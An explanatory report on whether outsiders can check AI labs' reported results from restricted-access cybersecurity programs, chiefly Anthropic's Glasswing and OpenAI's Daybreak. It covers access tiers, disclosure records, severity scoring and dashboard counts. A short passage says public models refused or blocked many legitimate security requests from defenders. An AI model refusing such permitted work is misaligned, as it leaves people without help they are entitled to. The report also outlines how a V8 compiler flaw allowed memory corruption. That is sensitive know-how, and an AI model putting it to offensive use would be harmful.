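# How outsiders can check AI labs' reports on restricted-access safety programs

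## Restricted-access programs and how software flaws are reported

In a restricted-access program, an AI lab gives a model, or a less safeguarded version of it, only to organisations (and sometimes individuals) that it has approved. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both built such programs for computer security work, mainly for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to do harm. Anthropic's began as Project Glasswing and is now part of its wider Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's is called Daybreak. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes a similar Google program, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails.

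The labs often publish results from these programs as large totals of flaws found. To judge those totals, readers need to know something about who is in the programs and how a flaw gets from a model's output to a public record.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 around a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners. They are three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but the announcement does not name them.

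Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose security skills came with its ability to write and reason about code. Anthropic reported that it could find previously unknown software flaws and write exploits (working attacks) for many of them, almost always without human steering. One of the flaws it found was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Attackers could use these abilities too, and Anthropic held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It also wanted to give the organisations behind widely used software a head start. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to participating organisations, so they receive something of value from the company whose claims they are best placed to confirm.

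On 2 June the program added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new members work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each must meet the company's security requirements before joining, and they were selected because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so unless they identify themselves, outsiders cannot know who most of the participants are or question them.

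Over the summer, Anthropic gave Glasswing members a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, and released Claude Fable 5, which made the model available to the public but blocked cyber work that could serve attack as well as defence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt and steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic therefore began to let security vendors run Mythos 5 inside their own tools.

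On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from a single level of reduced safeguards on its less capable models to three tiers that include the Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier, Specialized Access. The requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* get stricter with each tier. An individual researcher can enter the lowest tier with a government photo ID, a description of the work and basic account security, and can expect an answer in two days. A penetration-testing firm (one that breaks into clients' systems with their permission) must show some standing in the field, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, and applicants must explain what they cannot do in the tier below.

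It is odd that the Glasswing members ended up in Specialized Access. Anthropic describes it as a tier for offensive testing of systems like power grids and interbank transfers, with at most 25 users per organisation, and says most infrastructure operators doing defensive work do not need it. Many Glasswing members joined to scan their own code. Whatever the reason, a count of "Glasswing partners" from before October and a count of Specialized Access users from after it may not cover the same population.

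### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started from a different problem, which was that its public models were hindering defenders by refusing or blocking many security requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A developer about to fix the code and a thief who has copied it could both send that request in the same words. OpenAI therefore considers the person as well as the prompt, and users who verify their identity meet fewer refusals.

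By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a widely used web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration exploit. The same model under Trusted Access wrote one but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to a small group of defenders, also built the tools to run it against a live website. This preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable, so OpenAI was then restricting what the model would agree to do more than how skilled it was. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld the whole model with Mythos Preview.

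OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Daybreak brings together Trusted Access and Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes patches, under one name. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* lists Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among Daybreak's first partners. Both were already in Glasswing, so a few firms can compare the two labs' models directly.

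In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier. This model had extra training to find unknown flaws, build exploits and refuse less. In an internal OpenAI test of advanced attack-related requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and the general model under Blue completed 2%. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), both tiers are open to approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work, subject to identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. On 5 November OpenAI released the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of Red customers, and Shao reports that the company planned to extend it to all of Red within weeks.

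| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Offensive tests of critical infrastructure |
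| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing |

Security companies can also build the OpenAI models into services for their own customers. Those customers get the results, but access to the model stays with the security company, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

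Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak that OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, works partly in the open. It pays researchers to help open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the June announcement of the scheme, the researchers first ask the maintainers (the people responsible for the project) what they want examined and how they prefer to receive reports. The researchers then remove false and duplicate findings before anything reaches the maintainers, and test the patches. The first participants included cURL, Go and Python, and the number of projects has since risen to 41, according to the program's own page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

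Selective access has a commercial side that the labs play down in their announcements. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. In doing so, they also decide who can test a model and report whether it does what its maker claims.

### From a model's output to a public record

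Long before AI models began finding software flaws, security researchers handled them mainly through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix is out or a deadline (commonly 90 days) has passed. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". The aim is to get the fix to users with as little harm as possible, since publishing a flaw before there is a patch helps attackers most.

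For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to the model's report, V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly treat it as within the list and omit the check that would have caught the error. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects.

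At this point the report was only a candidate, a possible vulnerability that nobody had yet checked. The next step is triage, which means reproducing the candidate, deciding whether it is real and rating its severity. OpenAI's own researchers triaged the V8 flaw. Anthropic mostly leaves triage of its open-source scans to one of six outside security firms. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, describes two further steps before a report goes out, checking for an existing fix and writing a detailed explanation for the maintainer. This care is needed because maintainers already receive a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Several told Anthropic they had no capacity to spare, and some asked it to slow down. Others asked for the opposite and now get candidates straight from the model, without triage, so a flaw counted as "reported" in Anthropic's figures may not have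 been confirmed by a person.

OpenAI then reported the V8 flaw privately to Google, which wrote a patch and gave the flaw a public number, CVE-2026-15903. Normally the maintainer also publishes an advisory telling users which versions the flaw affects and which version fixes it. OpenAI had also found a second V8 flaw, which let an attacker out of the protective enclosure around the engine's memory, but OpenAI's post doesn't give a number for it.

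The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed flaw it lists a unique number and a short record with the affected product, a description and links. Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign the numbers, each within its own scope. Google numbers flaws in Chrome, for example, and the Linux kernel developers number flaws in the kernel. MITRE, the US non-profit that set up the catalogue in 1999, has served as a last resort for software that no other authority covers. An authority can reserve a number weeks or months before it publishes anything under it. The company whose product had the flaw often decides whether the flaw gets a number, which matters to anyone using CVE records as evidence.

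Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, which has its own public notice for flaws, the GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA). A maintainer can draft an advisory in private, work on the fix there with the person who reported the flaw, and publish it when the patch is ready. Each advisory has an identifier that starts with "GHSA". GitHub is also a CVE Numbering Authority, so the maintainer can request a CVE number at the same time, but does not have to. A flaw may therefore have both identifiers, only one, or neither. Anyone who combines a list of CVE records with a list of GHSAs without matching them will count some flaws twice.

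The usual scale for the severity of a software flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The rater answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a mistake by the user, and how badly it damages the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical.

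Under version 3.1 of the scale, a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, which anyone can trigger over the network but which only crashes the machine, scores 7.5. If it also gave the attacker full control, it would score 9.8. Raters have to use judgement in their answers, and a single answer can change the score considerably. A rater who decides that the crash is hard to bring about, and changes only that answer, gets 5.9, which is medium. Labs often report how many "high- or critical-severity" flaws their models have found. In Anthropic's open-source figures, that label is initially the model's own estimate, which a reviewer may later lower.

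### The two streams of Glasswing findings

Anthropic's results come from two separate activities carried out under the same name and with the same model. In the first, partners use the model to scan their own systems, where most of the code is closed-source. Each partner triages its own findings and sends them to its engineers, and Anthropic knows only what partners tell it about the findings. In the second, Anthropic scans open-source projects, more than 1,000 by late May, and puts what it finds through the triage and private reporting described above. The two activities overlap somewhat, since the launch terms also allowed partners to scan open-source code.

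The first stream is by far the larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the number of verified flaws found by partners at 129,000 or more, and the number it had found itself in open-source software at 5,500. The partner figure is based on a survey that only some partners answered. So more than 95% of the combined total are flaws that outsiders have the least information about. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it in the next release without telling anyone. If the flaw was in a service that runs on the company's own servers, customers have nothing to install and there may never be a CVE record.

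Outsiders can follow the second stream only once a fix is public. For example, anyone can now look up CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. When Anthropic gave its figures in May, only 65 of the estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to maintainers had a public advisory. Some maintainers patch flaws without publishing a notice, so Anthropic itself has to search for those fixes, with Claude, to know that they exist.

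Daybreak's results are similarly split between the private code that customers scan with Codex Security and the open-source projects in Patch the Planet.

The ordinary way to test a claim about a model is to run the model, but in a restricted-access program the lab chooses who may do that. The next best way is to examine what the model found, but most of the findings concern code that the public cannot read, and many of the rest must stay secret for a while because publishing them would help attackers. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it would also shield a lab that had counted carelessly or exaggerated. Publishing everything is not a solution while the flaws remain unpatched, so the question is which partial disclosures would let someone with no access to the model, and no special trust in its maker, discover that a reported result was wrong.

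## What makes a claim checkable from outside

A claim is checkable when an outsider could tell if it were false, without relying on the lab's word. A reader can test this by asking what an outsider would see if the claim were false.

Outsiders could check one of Anthropic's early claims about Mythos Preview but not another. In May, Anthropic wrote that the model had found the certificate flaw in wolfSSL. If there had been no such flaw, anyone comparing wolfSSL's code before and after the patch could have noticed, and wolfSSL's own developers certainly would have. At the April launch, Anthropic had announced "thousands" of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities without listing them. That claim may well have been true, but readers had no way to tell, because the announcement could have looked the same if there had been only hundreds. The security firm VulnCheck was surprised by how little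 evidence came with the claim and began its own list of CVE records credited to Anthropic, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) recounts.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad treatment of this problem for AI. Dozens of AI organisations had by then published ethics principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues therefore asked developers to make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. Their sample claims range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests. An investigator could catch a company breaking its data protocols, but it's hard to say what would count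 as breaking the promise about society's interests.

Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting AI developers' claims to be verifiable. People whom AI may harm deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Once claims can be verified, users and governments can raise their standards. And if no developer can show that it is being careful, each has more reason to cut corners to keep up with the others. They also warned that some important claims can't be verified.

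Their definition is looser than the test used here because the evidence can come from an auditor with private access to the lab. If only the lab's chosen auditor can confirm a claim, outsiders still can't check it, though the audit may be good evidence.

### Transparency, reproducibility and attestation

A lab can publish a lot about its systems without giving outsiders anything to test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, is 244 pages long. According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the card's security section has no count of previously unknown flaws, no list of CVE records and no false positive rate. Outsiders could far more easily test a single page that gave a project name, a version number and an input that crashes the program.

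Reproducing a result means repeating the work and getting the same answer, which usually requires access to the model. Anthropic published no reproduction steps with its launch post, system card or May update, and flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's main claims. That conclusion is too strong for individual bugs, because confirming a bug that Mythos found doesn't require access to Mythos.

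Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, signed a contract for access to Mythos but was never given access. Someone else ran the model on curl and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he and his colleagues spent some hours on the five and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg and his colleagues could therefore reject four of the five findings without access to the model.

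Attestation means that a party other than the lab states that it has examined a claim, and how. The reader then has to trust that party, and often also the arrangement under which the lab chose and paid it. Much recent research focuses on attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone isn't enough, because many details are rightly confidential and companies shouldn't be "checking their own homework". It proposes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

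*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes running tests inside secure hardware, so that the results can be trusted even when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour, the main kind of evidence in AI governance, can't verify the safety claims that governance now demands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the secure systems that auditors can use lag behind what is already possible.

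Most of this work is about whether a model or a company is safe. Claims about software flaws are in one way easier to check, because the flaws are in other people's code, and those people can check whether the flaws exist.

### Eight kinds of claim

Labs make at least eight kinds of claim about these programs, and each needs different evidence. In the table, the completeness and absence claims are invented. The others come from Anthropic's May update and its dashboard of open-source findings (Anthropic, 2026).

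| Kind | Example | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates in wolfSSL | One flaw, described well enough for someone else to reproduce it |
| Count | Anthropic has reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers | A list with one identifiable entry per vulnerability, and a rule for what counts as one |
| Rate | 94.2% of reviewed candidates were real | Both numbers behind the percentage, how the lab chose the sample, and verdicts that others can recheck |
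| Severity | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 flaws as high or critical | The reasons for each rating, and enough detail for another person to rate the flaw |
| Effect | Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer | A record of the outcome, and grounds for thinking it would have been worse without the model |
| Completeness | "The scan found every serious flaw in this library" | A search with a known miss rate (no number of findings is enough) |
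| Comparison | Mozilla fixed over ten times as many Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6 | Both models run on the same code, with the same effort and scoring |
| Absence | "Nobody has misused the model" | A search that would probably have found a case, and an account of who looked and where |

The easiest claim to prove is that a flaw exists, and outsiders can check it even if they can't use the model that found it. In October Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased internal model had built, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Reproducing a flaw shows that it is real, but not that the model found it unaided or that the discovery was new. For example, one of Anthropic's best-known findings is CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.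 But flyingpenguin argues that a fix for the same shared code dates from 2007 and was in the model's training data, so the model may have recalled the problem instead of discovering it. Outsiders can look up the old fix, but it is much harder to establish whether the model relied on it without access to the model and its training data.

Severity claims are partly matters of judgement, so people can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team accepted five, all as low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. The team put the reports on GitHub, where anyone can read them and decide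 who was right.

Claims about a program's effects are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened without it. A bank can confirm that it stopped a transfer, but it may not know whether its ordinary fraud checks would have stopped it too. Patches are easier to observe. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable proxy for impact than the number of confirmed flaws, but notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

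Unlike a claim that a flaw exists, a claim to have found every flaw can be refuted by a single missed one but not proved by any number of findings. The May scan of curl found one vulnerability. By November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, more than half of them after that scan. Some of the later ones may have been in code written since May, and nobody had claimed that the scan was complete, but the difference shows that a short list of findings is little evidence of how many flaws remain.

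A second, independent search of the same code would at least allow an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found half of the flaws on the first list, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws. That makes roughly 100 in total, of which the two searches together have found 70. The method assumes the searches are independent. Two AI models trained on similar data may well miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

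Comparisons go wrong mostly because the conditions differ. Mozilla used the two models on different versions of Firefox, so the tenfold difference may not be entirely due to the model. Stenberg's comparison may have understated Mythos, because the earlier AI tools that led to more fixes in curl had already found the easy bugs. He thought the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he admitted that it might do better on other code.

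### The case for demanding checkable reports

The argument for asking labs to report in checkable form rests on three premises.

Outsiders can't run the restricted model, and the released version is not the same model. They can run other models on the same code, and flyingpenguin reports that all eight freely downloadable models in one test matched Mythos's ability to detect flaws. If so, Mythos is less special than its reputation suggests, but we still don't know how many flaws it found.

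A lab benefits from reporting good results, which is a reason not to treat it as a neutral source, though not evidence that any particular figure is wrong. Anthropic, for example, was valued at about $2 trillion when it went public in November, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), and its security results are part of what it has to show customers and investors.

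A report gives readers little evidence if it would read the same whether the program went well or badly. Suppose a reader thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and the lab would publish the same upbeat paragraph 90% of the time after a good result and 80% of the time after a bad one. After reading it, the reader should put the chance of a good result at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, barely above the 50% they started with. Now suppose the paragraph contains details that outsiders could refute, so the lab would risk publishing it only 10% of the time after a bad result. The reader should then put the chance of a good result at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

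If this is right, readers should give uncheckable results little weight, and a lab that wants to be believed should publish claims that could embarrass it if they were wrong. Defenders of the labs have some replies.

Reputation gives labs some reason to report accurately, since a false figure would badly hurt a company that sells to banks and governments. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the change. Outsiders could hardly have caught the error, because most of the entries concerned were still sealed. But a lab's reputation suffers only from errors that somebody discovers, so this incentive is weakest for claims that outsiders can't check.

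Uncheckable claims also make it hard for a lab to answer its critics. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that much of the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically and that the company was in effect asking people to trust it. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied in the comments that Schneier couldn't say that either without the unreleased data.

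Outsiders can't count on the partners to speak up if Anthropic exaggerated. In the first weeks, partners had little freedom to do so because the program's terms kept findings inside it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed this in May, and partners may now share findings with the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. An Anthropic spokesperson told teiss that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. Many still have reason to keep quiet, because a company that disputes Anthropic's figure might have to reveal how many flaws its own products had. Each partner also knows only its own results, so none of them can tell whether the total is right.

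A claim is much easier to check when the lab gives a number and names the partner it applies to. Anthropic wrote in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare knows whether that is true and could object if it isn't. Nobody can object in the same way when Anthropic writes that "several" unnamed partners now find bugs more than ten times as fast.

The most serious objection to publishing more detail is that it would help attackers. Anthropic gave this reason for publishing only totals and a few examples in May, and promised much more detail once patches were widely deployed. The objection is plainly right for unpatched flaws, since attackers can learn where to look from even the name of an affected project. But it mostly justifies delaying the details. Attackers also couldn't use much of what outsiders need, such as what the lab counted as a vulnerability,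 how it chose the candidates for review and how many partners answered a survey.

### When silence is bad news

An economic argument called "unraveling" implies that good labs should publish checkable results without anyone demanding it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked it out in 1981 for sellers who know more about their product than buyers do. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) briefly summarizes the argument.

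Imagine four labs whose bug reports are correct 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. Each lab knows its own rate and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers know the four rates but not which lab has which, and they value a lab by the rate they expect of it. If all four stay silent, customers expect a rate of 60% from each, so the labs at 90% and 70% do better by publishing. The two labs still silent average 40%, so the lab at 50% publishes too. Only the lab at 30% is then silent, so customers can infer its rate.

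Several of the conditions fail in restricted-access programs. The most basic condition is that a lab can prove its rate and can't lie about it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), which reviews this line of work, also deals with sellers who give buyers verifiable information. If a lab at 30% can announce 90%, outsiders learn nothing from the announcement, and the best lab gains little by making one. Publishing can also do harm, because details of unpatched flaws help attackers, so even a lab with excellent results has a good reason not to publish them.

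Customers must also know that the lab has the information, and often it doesn't. Most of Anthropic's own open-source candidates, for instance, are still waiting for review. Suppose each of the four imaginary labs has only an even chance of having measured its rate. Customers can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a bad rate or has none to report. The labs at 90% and 70% still publish if they have measured. But customers now expect a silent lab's rate to be about 53%, so the labs at 50% and 30% stay silent even if they have measured, and both look better than they are.

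The argument can also fail when a firm doesn't know what its audience wants, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. This fits AI labs fairly well, because a high reported success rate at building attacks may attract a customer who wants a strong tool but alarm a regulator.

Finally, people have to be suspicious of silence, and many aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. These players revealed good news and tended to withhold bad news. Many of the other players were too trusting when they heard nothing, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

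Outsiders can fairly hold a lab's silence against it only when the lab must already have the information and could publish it easily and safely. For example, a lab that surveyed its partners knows how many answered. If it publishes a total from the survey without the response rate, readers can reasonably suspect that the rate was low. They have no similar reason for suspicion when a lab declines to name products in which it has found unpatched flaws, because naming them could help attackers.

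## Counts of findings and what they count

Anthropic publishes running totals of its open-source findings on a public dashboard. The 2 November 2026 version tracks them from when the model first flags a possible flaw to when a patch is released, and Anthropic counts something different at each stage.

| Stage | Total | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before any triage |
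| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms has examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 reports sent after a firm's review and 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainer has responded in any way |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainer has since released a fix |

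Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in the table without a firm's review, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones, and the ratio of the two, about 85%, is not the share of confirmed flaws that maintainers have heard about. The other 1,862 reports followed a firm's review, which leaves 4,147 confirmed findings that didn't reach a maintainer by that route. Some of those may be duplicates, but Anthropic also says it has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

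Anthropic also counts 733 public identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories). There are more identifiers than patches because one flaw can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, and a maintainer can get an identifier before releasing a fix.

### The true positive rate

The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, 17% of the total, and found 6,009 of them to be real. The true positive rate of 94.2% is 6,009 divided by 6,376, so it describes only the reviewed candidates. Without any assumption about the other 31,590, the number of real flaws could be anything from 6,009, if none of those are real, to 37,599, if all of them are. That is 16% to 99% of all candidates.

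Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so the firms didn't review a random sample, and readers can't assume the rate holds for the rest. This selection could raise the rate if the model produces stronger evidence for flaws it rates as severe, or lower it if the model rates flaws as severe because it has misinterpreted the code.

In May, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had upheld that rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied the same percentage to all 6,202, which assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed ones. Without that assumption, the figure could have been anything from 1,094 to 5,544.

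A fairly small random sample would resolve most of this uncertainty. If a firm reviewed 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, chosen at random, the share it confirmed would be within about five percentage points of the true share 19 times out of 20.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, a rate of 91.4%. By November the reviewed total had risen by 1,368, but the confirmed total had risen by 1,433. New reviews alone can't explain this, since confirming every newly reviewed candidate would have raised the rate to only 93.2%, not the 94.2% that the November totals give. Either the firms reversed at least 65 earlier rejections or Anthropic changed which findings it counts. There may well be an innocent explanation, such as Anthropic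 dropping rejected candidates that were duplicates, but Anthropic doesn't give one in its list of changes between updates. Outsiders can spot the discrepancy only because Anthropic publishes both numbers behind the percentage.

### Duplicates and withdrawals

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has other doubts about the rate, based on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings in which most entries are still sealed. In November VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, but marked only 217 as fixed. By then the true positive rate had risen to 94.2%, from 90.8% in May. Garrity suspected that the rate is never adjusted for duplicates and withdrawals.

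He is right about duplicates, as Anthropic acknowledges. A finding counts as a true positive if the firm judges the bug to be real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer never intends to fix it. Anthropic explains that the firm gives its verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. This is a defensible way to measure how often the model is right about code, but the 6,009 confirmed findings may represent fewer distinct flaws.

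Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. When others already knew about the bug, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. Garrity also took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue, which doesn't match these definitions. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it has edited the details and sealed them again under a new entry, so the 419 withdrawals aren't 419 errors. VulnCheck's comparison with September, when it counted two duplicates, is also questionable because the older ledger labelled those two entries "merged", according to EconoTimes.

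The duplicates matter to maintainers. Anthropic lowered three totals in November: all reports to maintainers, acknowledged reports, and direct reports. It didn't lower the total for reports sent after a firm's review, which suggests that most of the duplicates were direct reports. The 3,225 direct reports still on the dashboard plus the 1,654 duplicates make 4,879, close to the nearly 5,000 unverified reports that Anthropic said on 8 October it had sent maintainers. The match may be partly luck, since Anthropic presumably kept sending reports during October. But if it's roughly right, about a third of the reports that went straight to maintainers described a flaw that another Anthropic report already covered.

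VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest here. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and concluded that this interest explains the sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers false. He has an interest too, because he runs a small AI bug-finding service and recommends its methods in the same article.

Some errors came from people repeating the analysis. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) subtracted the duplicates and withdrawals from the ledger's 7,349 entries and described the remaining 5,276 as validated, real vulnerabilities. But most of these must be direct reports, which no firm had checked before Anthropic sent them.

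### 217 fixes or 629

VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic counts 629, and both numbers come from Anthropic. Cornelißen worked out that 629 is the dashboard's total of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, and 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". An entry is probably marked "fixed" only when Anthropic reveals the finding's details, normally around 45 days after the patch. Garrity could tell in September that the 202 entries then marked "fixed" came from 113 projects, which suggests those findings had been revealed, because Anthropic doesn't name a project before then. This delay would explain the difference of 412, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

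The two measures give very different trends. VulnCheck wrote in November that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. But Garrity had himself noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard then showed 421 patched findings. By that measure, the total had risen by 208.

Garrity has a stronger case on what outsiders can confirm. Anyone can look up a fix once Anthropic has revealed the finding, but for the other 412 or so, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for now. His separate list of CVE records credited to Anthropic had 442 entries in November, which also suggests that 217 undercounts what maintainers have fixed.

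The share of flaws patched depends on the denominator. The 629 patches are 1.7% of all candidates, 12.4% of reported findings and 17.3% of acknowledged ones. The last figure is slightly too high because Anthropic counts a patch even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck divides 217 by all candidates and gets about 0.6%. Dividing by candidates shows how little of the model's output has led to safer software so far. It's a poor measure of the model's accuracy or the maintainers' diligence, since maintainers can't patch flaws that nobody has reported to them.

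Reported findings are a better denominator, but many of the reports are recent. In late August the ledger had 2,298 entries marked reported or fixed. Going by that figure, more than half of November's 5,087 reports had been with maintainers for less than ten weeks, and the usual deadline is 90 days.

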